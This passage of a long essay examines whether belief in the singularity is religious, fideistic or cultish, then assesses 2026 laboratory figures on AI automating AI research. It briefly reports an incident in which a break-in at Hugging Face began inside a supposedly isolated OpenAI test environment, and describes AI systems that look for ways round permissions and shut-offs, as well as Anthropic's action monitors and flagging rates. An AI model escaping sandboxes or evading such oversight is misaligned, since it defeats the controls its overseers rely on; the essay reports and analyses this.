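Geraci says people should examine the religion in these predictions because they shape public discussion whether or not they are plausible. He doesn't claim that the resemblance to religion makes them false. The novelist Charles Stross was less careful when he traced transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, to the Russian religious thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted to resurrect everyone who had ever died. In *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a LessWrong discussion of Stross's post, one reader replied that this ancestry matters only if modern transhumanists share Fedorov's mistakes. Another, who was less sympathetic to transhumanism than most of the forum, still thought the argument looked like guilt by association.

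A theory can resemble a religious belief and still be right. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Observations later supported him. Some believers in the singularity don't regard the comparison to religion as an insult. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) says that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

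The resemblance does matter to readers who can't check the arguments and have to rely on the people who make them. Someone who longs to live forever has a motive to believe that the necessary technology will arrive within his lifetime. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. That is a reason to discount his confidence in the date, but it doesn't weaken Good's argument.

### Belief without evidence

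Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, make the most formal case that belief in the singularity goes beyond the evidence. They define fideism as the view that people ought to believe something momentous despite having little or no evidence for it. They compare the singularity with the miracles of the Christian creeds because they are all "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed", but stress that they don't consider the singularity supernatural.

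They allow only three bases for believing in such an event. A rationalist needs a logically valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. An empiricist needs to have directly perceived the event or the beings involved in it. Anyone who believes without meeting either standard is a fideist. Nobody can perceive the future, so no forecast can meet the empiricist standard, and only an argument that meets the rationalist one can keep the belief from being fideism.

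The argument they examine is Good's, in the form that the philosopher David Chalmers gave it in 2010. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People will create AI as intelligent as they are.
2. If such AI exists, it will create AI more intelligent than people.
3. If AI more intelligent than people exists, it will create superintelligence.

Superintelligence follows if all three premises are true. Bringsjord and colleagues concentrate on the first, which they say isn't certain because human minds might be more powerful than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If so, and if AI systems are ordinary computers, AI might never match people. They add that nobody has refuted this possibility beyond reasonable doubt.

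They may be right about that, but few people share their view of the mind. According to Geraci, most of the *IEEE Spectrum* contributors who doubted the singularity still accepted that the brain is a computer and that a machine could in principle equal it. A premise can also be probable without being beyond reasonable doubt, so a believer can still avoid the charge.

To show that the first premise isn't even probable, Bringsjord and colleagues turn to what machines could do in 2012. A sharp toddler, they write, "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse. No computer could take a mathematical description of a function and write a program for it, even for functions as simple as those in an introductory programming course. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument", and both examples have aged badly. Language models now hold long conversations and write working programs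 from descriptions in plain English. Vinge, in a reply to the chapter, already thought the programming task sounded feasible with the computers of 2012. (Taken literally, nobody could write a program for every function, because some functions have no program, but that limit applies to people too.)

The last argument from Bringsjord and colleagues doesn't depend on what machines can do. If believers know that machines more intelligent than people will probably arrive, they must know what would make those machines more intelligent. Bringsjord and colleagues searched the literature for an explanation and found none that satisfied them. They don't accept speed as an answer. An algorithm for perfect chess already exists, so aliens who used it to play unbeatable chess would merely have faster hardware than ours.

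But people can often predict that something will surpass them without knowing how. Racehorse breeders produced faster horses long before anyone understood muscle cells. Speed alone may also be enough for a machine to surpass people. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a machine that passes Turing's test of human-like conversation and then runs much faster. If such a machine thought like a good engineer but a thousand times faster, it could do a thousand years of thinking in one year, and its effects on the world would not depend on whether philosophers were impressed.

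### Who actually counts as a fideist?

The standard that Bringsjord and colleagues apply is in one way too easy for believers to meet, because it requires only that each premise be probable. If each of the three premises has a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 22%. For the argument to make superintelligence more likely than not, the premises would have to average about 80%. Someone could therefore pass this test for rational belief and still have no good reason to expect superintelligence.

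The standard also makes it too easy to call people fideists. Someone who offers a poor argument is mistaken, but isn't a fideist unless they think it is right to believe without evidence. A second reader of the LessWrong discussion similarly complained that if the singularity is improbable, its critics should simply argue that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little agreement among philosophers about which thinkers count as fideists.

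The charge does not apply to much of the movement, which never claimed to know that the singularity was coming. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 only that no one could confidently predict or rule out human-level AI within a few decades. The charge does not apply even to Chalmers, because Bringsjord and colleagues define belief in the singularity as expecting it within a century, and they note that he allows for several centuries.

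*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011), an earlier abstract, compared belief in the singularity to "a religious view of the lowest order". The published chapter is milder and says that the singularity may happen. The milder criticism fairly applies to anyone who calls the singularity inevitable and can't say what would count against it. Kurzweil comes closest to that description, although he at least offers a century of data on the price of computing.

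### Who gains from the belief

The science journalist John Horgan once found all this funny. In 2008 he was the token sceptic at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of people and described an unpleasant drug trip in which he became a godlike cosmic computer. The same year he wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that scientists and engineers should be solving the world's problems rather than indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

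In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) says that the idea of the singularity now scares him, because ChatGPT caught him by surprise and because some of the richest men in the world have taken up versions of the idea while growing close to President Trump, who has promoted AI investment and cut AI regulation. Horgan used to describe a harmless club for people too clever to worship God, but he now describes an ideology that excuses the pursuit of money and power.

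He relies partly on *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics. Becker examines whether superintelligence, immortality and the settlement of space are feasible or desirable, and what their advocates want from them. In Horgan's summary, the advocates gain intellectual cover by appealing to the trillions of people who might live in the future, because they can then present their ambitions as altruism. Becker shows audiences a clip of Altman saying that climate change will not be especially hard to deal with once a really powerful superintelligence exists.

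That remark shows how a distant promise can excuse present harm. Data centres use energy now. Altman will have been right if a superintelligence arrives in time and solves the problem, but if it arrives late or never, the emissions will already be in the air. People outside the company bear that risk without having been consulted.

Horgan is less convincing when he says science has stalled. He claims there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008. Drugs that release the brakes on the immune system reached patients in 2011, and the research behind them won a Nobel Prize in 2018. His claim is too strong, even though these drugs help only a minority of patients.

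Lanier's version of the charge doesn't require anyone to be greedy. In a 2000 essay he attacked "cybernetic totalism", the belief that people are best understood as a kind of computer program. He later warned that a machine can seem intelligent because its users have lowered their standards. They follow a poor recommendation or accept a stilted answer and give the software credit for understanding them. The engineers also benefit, since people who treat a program as a mind are less likely to hold its makers responsible. This is a good warning about how people use AI, and would be even if a superintelligence arrived next year.

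### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres set out the most political version in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a modern creed of spreading minds through space), rationalism, effective altruism (the attempt to do good as efficiently as possible) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the prejudices of eugenics remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They also argue that talk of safety and benefit to humanity helps the companies evade accountability.

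Linking transhumanism to eugenics is a grave accusation. Crockford records that American eugenics programmes sterilised between 60,000 and 70,000 people from 1907 to 1976, many without consent. The historical link is real, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. But Huxley's history doesn't establish what an engineer at OpenAI believes. That would take evidence about people working on AI now, such as what they say, whom they hire and whom their products harm. Evidence of harm from biased systems would be damning whatever the developers' intellectual ancestors thought.

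Critics also object to the TESCREAL category. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything about Silicon Valley. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist, although he is supposedly allied with them. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies machine intelligence, calls the term highly polemical and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

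The movements grouped under the label do share members, donors and premises, and people who want to race towards AGI and people who want to ban it often agree that the whole future depends on it. But the label is a poor guide to what those people want. It covers both the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that slowing AI causes deaths, and Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt. Gebru and Torres themselves urge researchers to work on defined tasks with safety protocols rather than on AGI. The Superintelligence Statement makes nearly the same distinction, between AI tools and superintelligence, although many of the people behind it would fall under the label.

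### What makes a group a cult

None of these critics needs the word "cult", because profiting from an exaggerated promise is a familiar business practice that people can criticise in any company. Horgan uses the word freely without defining it. Scholars of religion mostly avoid it and prefer "new religious movement", which doesn't presuppose that a group does harm.

In 1979 the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge sorted what they called cults by how organised they are. Followers of an audience cult only read the books and attend the lectures. A client cult sells its followers a service, and a cult movement is a full religious organisation. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton focused instead on harm, and in 1991 he listed three signs of a destructive cult: a charismatic leader who increasingly becomes an object of worship, a process of coercive persuasion, and exploitation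 of the members by the leader and an inner circle.

An idea can't meet Lifton's criteria for a cult, because it has no leader and no members to exploit. Calling the idea of an intelligence explosion a cult makes no more sense than calling the germ theory of disease one, though one can still ask whether such an explosion is likely.

The loose movement around the idea resembles an audience cult in that, for most followers, it has consisted of books, blogs and an annual conference. But Stark and Bainbridge were classifying religions, which they thought must make supernatural assumptions. Under Yudkowsky's principles, the singularity must be a natural event that people bring about with machines, which excludes such assumptions. The movement also fits Lifton's list poorly. It has several rival leaders who want opposite things, no membership to revoke, and many followers who have never met any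 of the leaders. Some people have certainly deferred to Yudkowsky or Kurzweil more than they should, but fans of many living writers also defer to them too much.

Transhumanist groups easily count as religious under a looser definition, which Geraci takes from the historian David Chidester. For Chidester, religion means negotiating what it is to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. He calls something an "authentic fake" when it is fraudulent but still does what a religion does, such as building a community and giving life meaning, and Geraci applies the phrase to Apocalyptic AI. But Chidester has also found religious functions in baseball, Coca-Cola and Tupperware. His definition is useful for studying what the singularity means to its followers, but not for judging whether they are wrong or dangerous.

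Bainbridge's career shows that the academic label settles little. Two decades after helping to classify cults, he was running conferences and programmes at the US National Science Foundation that promoted merging technologies to enhance human beings. He also helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to make mind uploading possible. He joined the movement on the grounds that it wasn't a religion. According to Geraci, he expects technology to drive out religion by supplying real rewards in place of psychological compensation.

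### Way of the Future and the Zizians

Particular groups can meet definitions of a faith or cult that the wider movement doesn't. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded Way of the Future in California in 2015 as a non-profit religious corporation. Its stated purpose was to help create a "Godhead" made of AI.

Way of the Future is the clearest example of a religion of the singularity, and it has little in common with a destructive cult. Levandowski took no salary. When he closed the church, a decision that became public in 2021, he gave its funds of about $170,000 to a civil rights organisation. The sum hadn't changed since 2017. He reopened the church in 2023, claiming that a couple of thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it. Some commentators have wondered whether the church was a joke or a tax arrangement. Either way,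 it was mostly one man's project, so it is almost no evidence about people who expect AI to surpass humans but don't worship it.

The Zizians are a far more serious case. They were a small circle around a blogger who wrote as Ziz, and several came from the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. American authorities have linked the circle to six deaths between 2022 and 2025: a landlord in California, a married couple in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two associates of the circle itself.

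The deaths are established, but most claims about who was responsible for them are still allegations. Prosecutors charged several people with murder, and none of those cases had reached a verdict by the end of 2025. Charges against individual members also don't establish that a leader ordered anything. Acquaintances have described intense psychological pressure inside the circle, which would fit Lifton's second sign, though this is testimony rather than a court's finding.

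How much this reflects on the wider movement depends partly on the group's relationship with it. The group was openly hostile to the movement by 2019. That November, police arrested four people from the group at a protest outside a reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation closely tied to MIRI. The protesters accused both organisations of misconduct. Violent splinter groups have broken away from causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion, and nobody has counted how often movements of this size produce one. Without such a count, a single case can't show that the rationalist community is unusually dangerous.

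Part of the case does bear on other people. The circle took ideas about refusing to yield to threats from discussions of decision theory in and around MIRI, and it shared the belief that the entire future may depend on what a few people do now. Anyone confident enough in that belief can make almost any act look justified. Yudkowsky saw the problem and argued in 2008 that people should distrust their own reasoning when it leads them toward doing harm for a greater good. This is sensible advice, but it only works for people willing to doubt themselves.

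### Dissent, authority and failed dates

Yudkowsky also answered the cult charge directly in his 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult". He argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultish behaviour unless its members keep working against it, much as a cooled house warms up again when someone turns off the air conditioning. He added that a worthy cause needs as much of this effort as a silly one. This is a better answer than a flat denial because it implies that the charge may become true later and that people should keep checking.

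The movement has allowed public criticism. The Summit had Horgan as a speaker in 2008, and Vinge and Kurzweil wrote replies to their critics for the book that contained the fideism argument. In 2021 a former MIRI researcher published a long account on LessWrong of secrecy and psychological strain around the institute, and people debated it there in hundreds of public comments. Groups that control their members rarely allow this on their own websites. Public argument doesn't prove that the account was right or that anyone acted on it, but it makes it much easier for members to criticize the group or leave.

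The record on authority is less good, because one man was able to stop a whole forum from discussing an idea. In 2010 a LessWrong user suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea, which readers called Roko's basilisk, for several years. Few people seem to have taken the basilisk seriously, but the ban made it famous. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, treats such thought experiments as implicit religion. She finds a tension in these communities, which are openly atheist and pride themselves on their rationality but return to religious themes.

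Failed predictions are another test. Two of the early forecasts that Bringsjord and colleagues list have failed: Good's for 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast for 2021. Good had said only that his machine was more likely than not, so one miss is only mild evidence against him. Yudkowsky withdrew his early views instead of reinterpreting them. By 2012, nine years before the forecast date, the 1996 essay was in a folder named "obsolete" on his website.

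The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return in 1844. When that didn't happen, some of his followers decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it. Altman's claim that humanity has already passed the event horizon may also be untestable, because he hasn't said what the world would look like if it hadn't. Kurzweil's prediction that AI will be able to do everything people can by 2029 is much easier to test, though if it fails he could change what "everything" means instead of admitting the mistake.

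## Whether superhuman AI is an engineering programme

A missed date counts against a forecaster, but it doesn't show that a project isn't engineering, because engineers often miss dates. An engineering programme differs from a hope in four testable ways: it has a specified target, a method for reaching it, measurements that show progress, and results that its own members would have to count as failure.

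The Apollo programme met all four tests. In 1961 President Kennedy set the target of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. NASA chose its method the next year: a small lander would leave a ship in lunar orbit and later rejoin it. Astronauts then practised joining spacecraft in Earth orbit, so engineers knew this step worked before lives depended on it near the Moon. If nobody had landed by the deadline, the programme would clearly have failed.

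A programme can pass these tests and still not succeed. Fusion researchers have measured their progress for decades but have not yet supplied anyone with electricity. A goal that fails the tests may still be achievable, since people wanted to fly long before they had a method.

### The 2000s: a target without a method

In his *Omni* column of January 1983, Vinge was more certain of the result than of how people would reach it. Fisher and Severini quote his view that the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". A novelist can hold this view, and perhaps so can a forecaster with a reliable trend to extend, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to build first.

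Ten years later Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence but had no method for any of them. He based his thirty-year forecast largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware. Faster chips help with almost every way of building AI, but they don't supply the program to run. He was more careful in 1995, when he called his vision "very narrow", according to Elon University. He claimed only that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, they will soon afterwards make smarter ones, or cause them to be made. This doesn't explain how to build the first machines.

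Vinge took the possibility that the singularity would not happen more seriously than most of his followers did. His 1993 essay described what he would expect to see in that case. Hardware would level off because people couldn't automate the design of ever more complicated machines, and nothing would ever "wake up". His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* also lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

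The Singularity Institute set out to do the missing engineering. It first aimed to build a "seed AI", a program that understood its own code just well enough to start improving it. In 2001 it began to design a programming language called Flare, but abandoned it before it was usable. Yudkowsky also wrote a long theoretical paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which proposed building a mind in five layers: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In 2008 the Institute helped to launch OpenCog, an open-source project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which produced working software but no general intelligence.

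The Institute therefore had a target, but it was too imprecise for anyone to tell whether a given program had reached it. The Institute changed methods every few years, published no score that showed progress, and named no result that would have persuaded it to stop. This was legitimate speculative research by a small group, but it wasn't yet engineering.

Yudkowsky had one good reason for not building prototypes. Once he believed that a careless seed AI could kill everyone, it seemed reckless to build a partial version to see what happened. But outsiders have nothing to check if a project can't safely test its product until the product is finished.

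### What the sceptics objected to

Some of the most useful criticism was older than the movement. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, that researchers fooled themselves with names, labelling part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understood. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. He also made fun of papers that described a grand design and then admitted that the author had written only a preliminary version of the program. The same complaint about names could be made about Yudkowsky's top layer, because "deliberation" named an ability that nobody knew how to program.

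In a 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised writers who start with an ability that might be possible, work out what would follow, and then treat the consequences as a problem for today, forgetting the "if". Vinge's narrow claim of 1995 is easy to misuse in this way. People accept reasoning from an "if" when it is used to plan flood defences, because there are records of earlier floods. Nordmann's objection was fair while there was no record of machines doing research, but it weakens as that record grows.

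Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, wrote in *WIRED* that the singularity is "mostly believed by people not working in artificial intelligence", since those who do work in it know how hard it is to give a machine even a little intelligence. XPRIZE's *Does the Singularity Need a Makeover?*, from about 2021, quotes him alongside two technical leads on an AI prize. Sean McGregor thought the singularity would arrive eventually but was a long way off. Neama Dadkhahnikoo said that AI "cannot have novel thoughts, it cannot do art", but in 2022 a picture made with an image generator won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Walsh's point about who believes in the singularity has also dated, since the heads of several leading AI companies now announce it themselves, though unlike most of Walsh's colleagues at the time, they have shares to sell.

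Other sceptics thought machines lacked something that no amount of progress would supply. Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, a collection of papers for and against, listed curiosity, intuition, purpose and humour among the parts of human intelligence that believers in the singularity ignore. Their best example comes from the search for gravitational waves. A detector in Washington State picked up a signal from two merging neutron stars, but software had discarded the matching signal from a second detector in Louisiana because of a glitch there. Reed Essick, a scientist, found the discarded signal by going through the data by hand.

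The two editors concluded from one program's mistake that AI "by itself will never entirely replace human intelligence". The mistake is good evidence that people should have checked that program, but it can't show what AI will never do, because somebody could have written a better program soon afterwards. The editors were more convincing about their own subject when they admitted that contributors on both sides of their collection offered much "wishful thinking and imagination" and little trustworthy data.

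The philosopher John Searle long argued that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. His argument doesn't affect the engineering, because engineers who set out to build a machine that designs better chips than any person will have succeeded once it does so, whether or not it understands what a chip is.

In *Future of AI 5* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence rightly complained that most believers in the singularity hardly mentioned data, although "it is through data that our intelligent systems are built". He was less worried about AI taking over than about DeepMind's deal with a London hospital for the records of 1.6 million patients, whom nobody had consulted. He also said that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, was "domain-focussed and data-inefficient". Language models have since moved beyond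 a single domain, but they are still data-inefficient. They train on trillions of words, far more than any child hears while learning to talk.

### The method that the 2000s lacked

Data turned out to be a large part of the missing method. Engineers train a big neural network on enormous amounts of text, then train it further by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes most progress as routine: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps in more detail. Researchers design an improvement, write tests of performance, build software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and put the ideas that work into a main training run. Failure at any step can stall the whole process.

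Building neural networks is recognisably engineering, even though nobody can read the finished network. Shipbuilders made good ships for centuries before anyone could calculate how water flows around a hull, but they learned by trial and error, and some of their ships sank.

OpenAI has also named targets and dates. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, Altman said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced it had reached the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

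Altman stated the goal in advance, so OpenAI could have missed it. The idea of a seed AI offered no comparable test. But the goal is still loose, because OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. In the six months before the announcement, researchers had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the tasks in the definition are longer. The 2028 target is even vaguer. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, which arguably describes the intern as well.

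### The laboratories' own figures

OpenAI's main figure is that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers agents could replace. Ten agents that spent eight hours each failing at the same task would add ten agent-workdays to the total. A more telling sign is that one OpenAI team stopped holding help sessions for researchers with broken experiments because attendance had fallen. High-level planning is still a tiny part of what the agents do.

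Anthropic has published more measurements, several of which follow the same task from one model to the next.

| Anthropic's measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines of code vary in value |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Claude judges success, and the tasks change |
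| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Depends on how slow the starting code was |
| Claude's next research step judged better than a person's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic uses AI to help rate the work |

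The speed-up test is the clearest of these. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that nobody would get a 52-fold speed-up in real training, but the comparison between models is fair and doesn't depend on opinion.

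The test of research judgement is much less impressive than it looks, because Claude only had to improve on choices already known to be poor. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had followed a direction that turned out badly, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

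The last row of the table comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, announced in September. It uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher. None of it had reached AL5. The company worked out these shares from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

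All these figures are self-reported, and Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published the June figures. The company also published results that count against it, including the 20%. It would be better still if outsiders could repeat the measurements. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its employees.

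### How much faster the research goes

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In the company's March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. But the company said in its August risk report that research is significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

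These numbers can all be right. Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes part of a job eight times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes twice as fast only if the faster part used to take 57% of the time. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

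The poll is probably the least reliable of the three. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, notes that it is hard to get calibrated answers from such surveys. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about 2026, but people's ability to judge their own speed has presumably not improved as much.

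The work left for people is mostly choosing problems and deciding which results to trust, and Anthropic considers the objection that this work matters most. It answers that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that progress between them is incremental work of the kind Claude is good at. It adds that a team would cover far more ground than before if its members spent all their time choosing directions while Claude did everything else. Both points are reasonable, but they support a large gain in productivity rather than a machine that can do without the team.

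There is little outside evidence on this point. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that a peer-reviewed workshop accepted a fully AI-generated paper for the first time in 2025, but workshops usually have lower acceptance standards than the main conference. The report adds that the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains short".

The economist Daron Acemoglu gave a reason to expect AI to be better at engineering than at choosing problems. In a passage quoted by Fisher and Severini, he argues that where nobody has good information about the desired outcome, an AI system learns mostly from what people do in similar situations, and so won't do better than they do. A program's running time is very good information about the outcome, and Claude is far better than people at making programs run faster. It is hard to score whether a research question is worth two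 years of someone's life. Acemoglu's argument will fail if researchers find a way to train judgement without copying it from people, and Anthropic thinks AI may eventually acquire research taste, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most thorough case against expecting a sudden transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep improving. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world, but over decades and with people in charge.

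Technological change happens in four stages that headlines treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws gradually change to suit them. The first stage can advance very fast while the last hardly moves. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged the whole factory floor around small motors at each machine and retrained their workers.

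Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be. They describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but outside researchers later found that it missed two thirds of cases. One sign it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time a warning isn't much use.

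They also distrust benchmarks. An AI system that passes the bar exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, but a lawyer's job is different work. Much of what professionals know isn't written down, so developers can collect it only by deploying imperfect systems and learning from the results, as the makers of self-driving cars have had to do on real roads.

AI research is no exception, in their view. The number of papers has been doubling in under two years, but they doubt that understanding has grown as quickly, because researchers crowd around fashionable ideas. This is how the field came to neglect neural networks for decades. Automating more of the research might make the crowding worse.

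Finally, they argue that people worry too much about intelligence and too little about power. In their view, humans became powerful by using tools, and people who use AI will be more powerful than people who don't. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of supervising AI systems, with ordinary safeguards such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs.

The best-known reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, came that summer from the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. They argued that people don't always wait for their institutions to adopt AI. Doctors and lawyers had begun asking chatbots about their cases almost as soon as chatbots existed, whether or not their employers approved. They also argued that an intelligence explosion needs only a few AI companies to use their own systems, not hospitals or law firms, and that these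 companies are the keenest and best-informed customers.

Events since then have strengthened the second half of that reply. Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code to over 80% in about fifteen months, faster than any factory electrified. But the backlog of code reviews at Anthropic is the kind of obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor said automation would meet, and it arose even at a company very willing to automate.

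Their argument is therefore strong about hospitals, courts and the wider economy, and it gives good reason to distrust anyone who uses a benchmark to predict the date of social upheaval. It is weaker as a forecast of what happens inside AI laboratories, which adoption affects mainly through funding. If customers adopt AI slowly, companies will eventually struggle to pay for the chips their experiments need.

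The safeguards they recommend have also proved fallible in the past year. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Limited permissions and shut-offs are sensible, but they have to work on systems that, unlike electric motors, look for ways round them.

### Capability, safety and the explosion

Building more capable AI is now an engineering programme. The companies have a method, repeated measurements and dated targets, and the public can see when they miss them. Anthropic has said that progress might stall if extra computing power stops helping, if the judgement that distinguishes great researchers requires a new kind of model, or if chips and electricity run short. It thinks a stall is unlikely because no measured ability has levelled off yet. Nobody has given a date by which the absence of superhuman AI would show that the present method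 had failed.

Making such AI safe is at an earlier stage. The goal, a system that does what its makers intend, is clear enough in words, but nobody can yet measure how a system would behave once it could no longer be stopped, which is the case that matters. Companies measure what they can. In August, Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at a time, and an automatic monitor checked their actions before they were carried out. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in a month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a person. These figures don't include anything the monitors missed.

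OpenAI admits that it has not yet found a safe route to full recursive self-improvement with AI that stays aligned. The size of the safety effort is also hard to judge. Safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week in July, but some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

AI may help here. Anthropic set agents the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. A safety method that works only on small models doesn't answer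 Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection.

The intelligence explosion is a prediction about what capable AI would cause, so building a good product would neither confirm nor refute it. Whether the explosion happens depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability also doubles the pace of research, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

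| Effort needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months taken by the first four doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | An explosion within four years |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2.5 times as much | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | Slower and slower progress |

The numbers are invented, and small changes to them greatly change the result. AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. If a doubling of ability raised the pace only 1.4 times because experiments had to wait for chips, the doublings in the first row would take 12, 12.9 and 13.8 months, and there would be no explosion. OpenAI expects computing power to become more important as other obstacles shrink.

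We can't tell from the published measures which row of the table we are in, because they record how much of the work AI does, whereas the table depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Even 100% automation could be consistent with the bottom row. Research could also speed up substantially before AI automates all of it, a possibility that METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking, so a regulator who waited for AL5 might wait too long.

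The useful measurement would be the time between equally large improvements in AI as it takes over more of the research, with the number of chips held roughly constant. If that time kept shrinking, Good's argument would have its first real support. If AI came to lead nearly all the research and the time stayed the same or grew, the prediction would have failed, however capable the AI had become.

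## Whether superhuman AI within decades is a reasonable forecast

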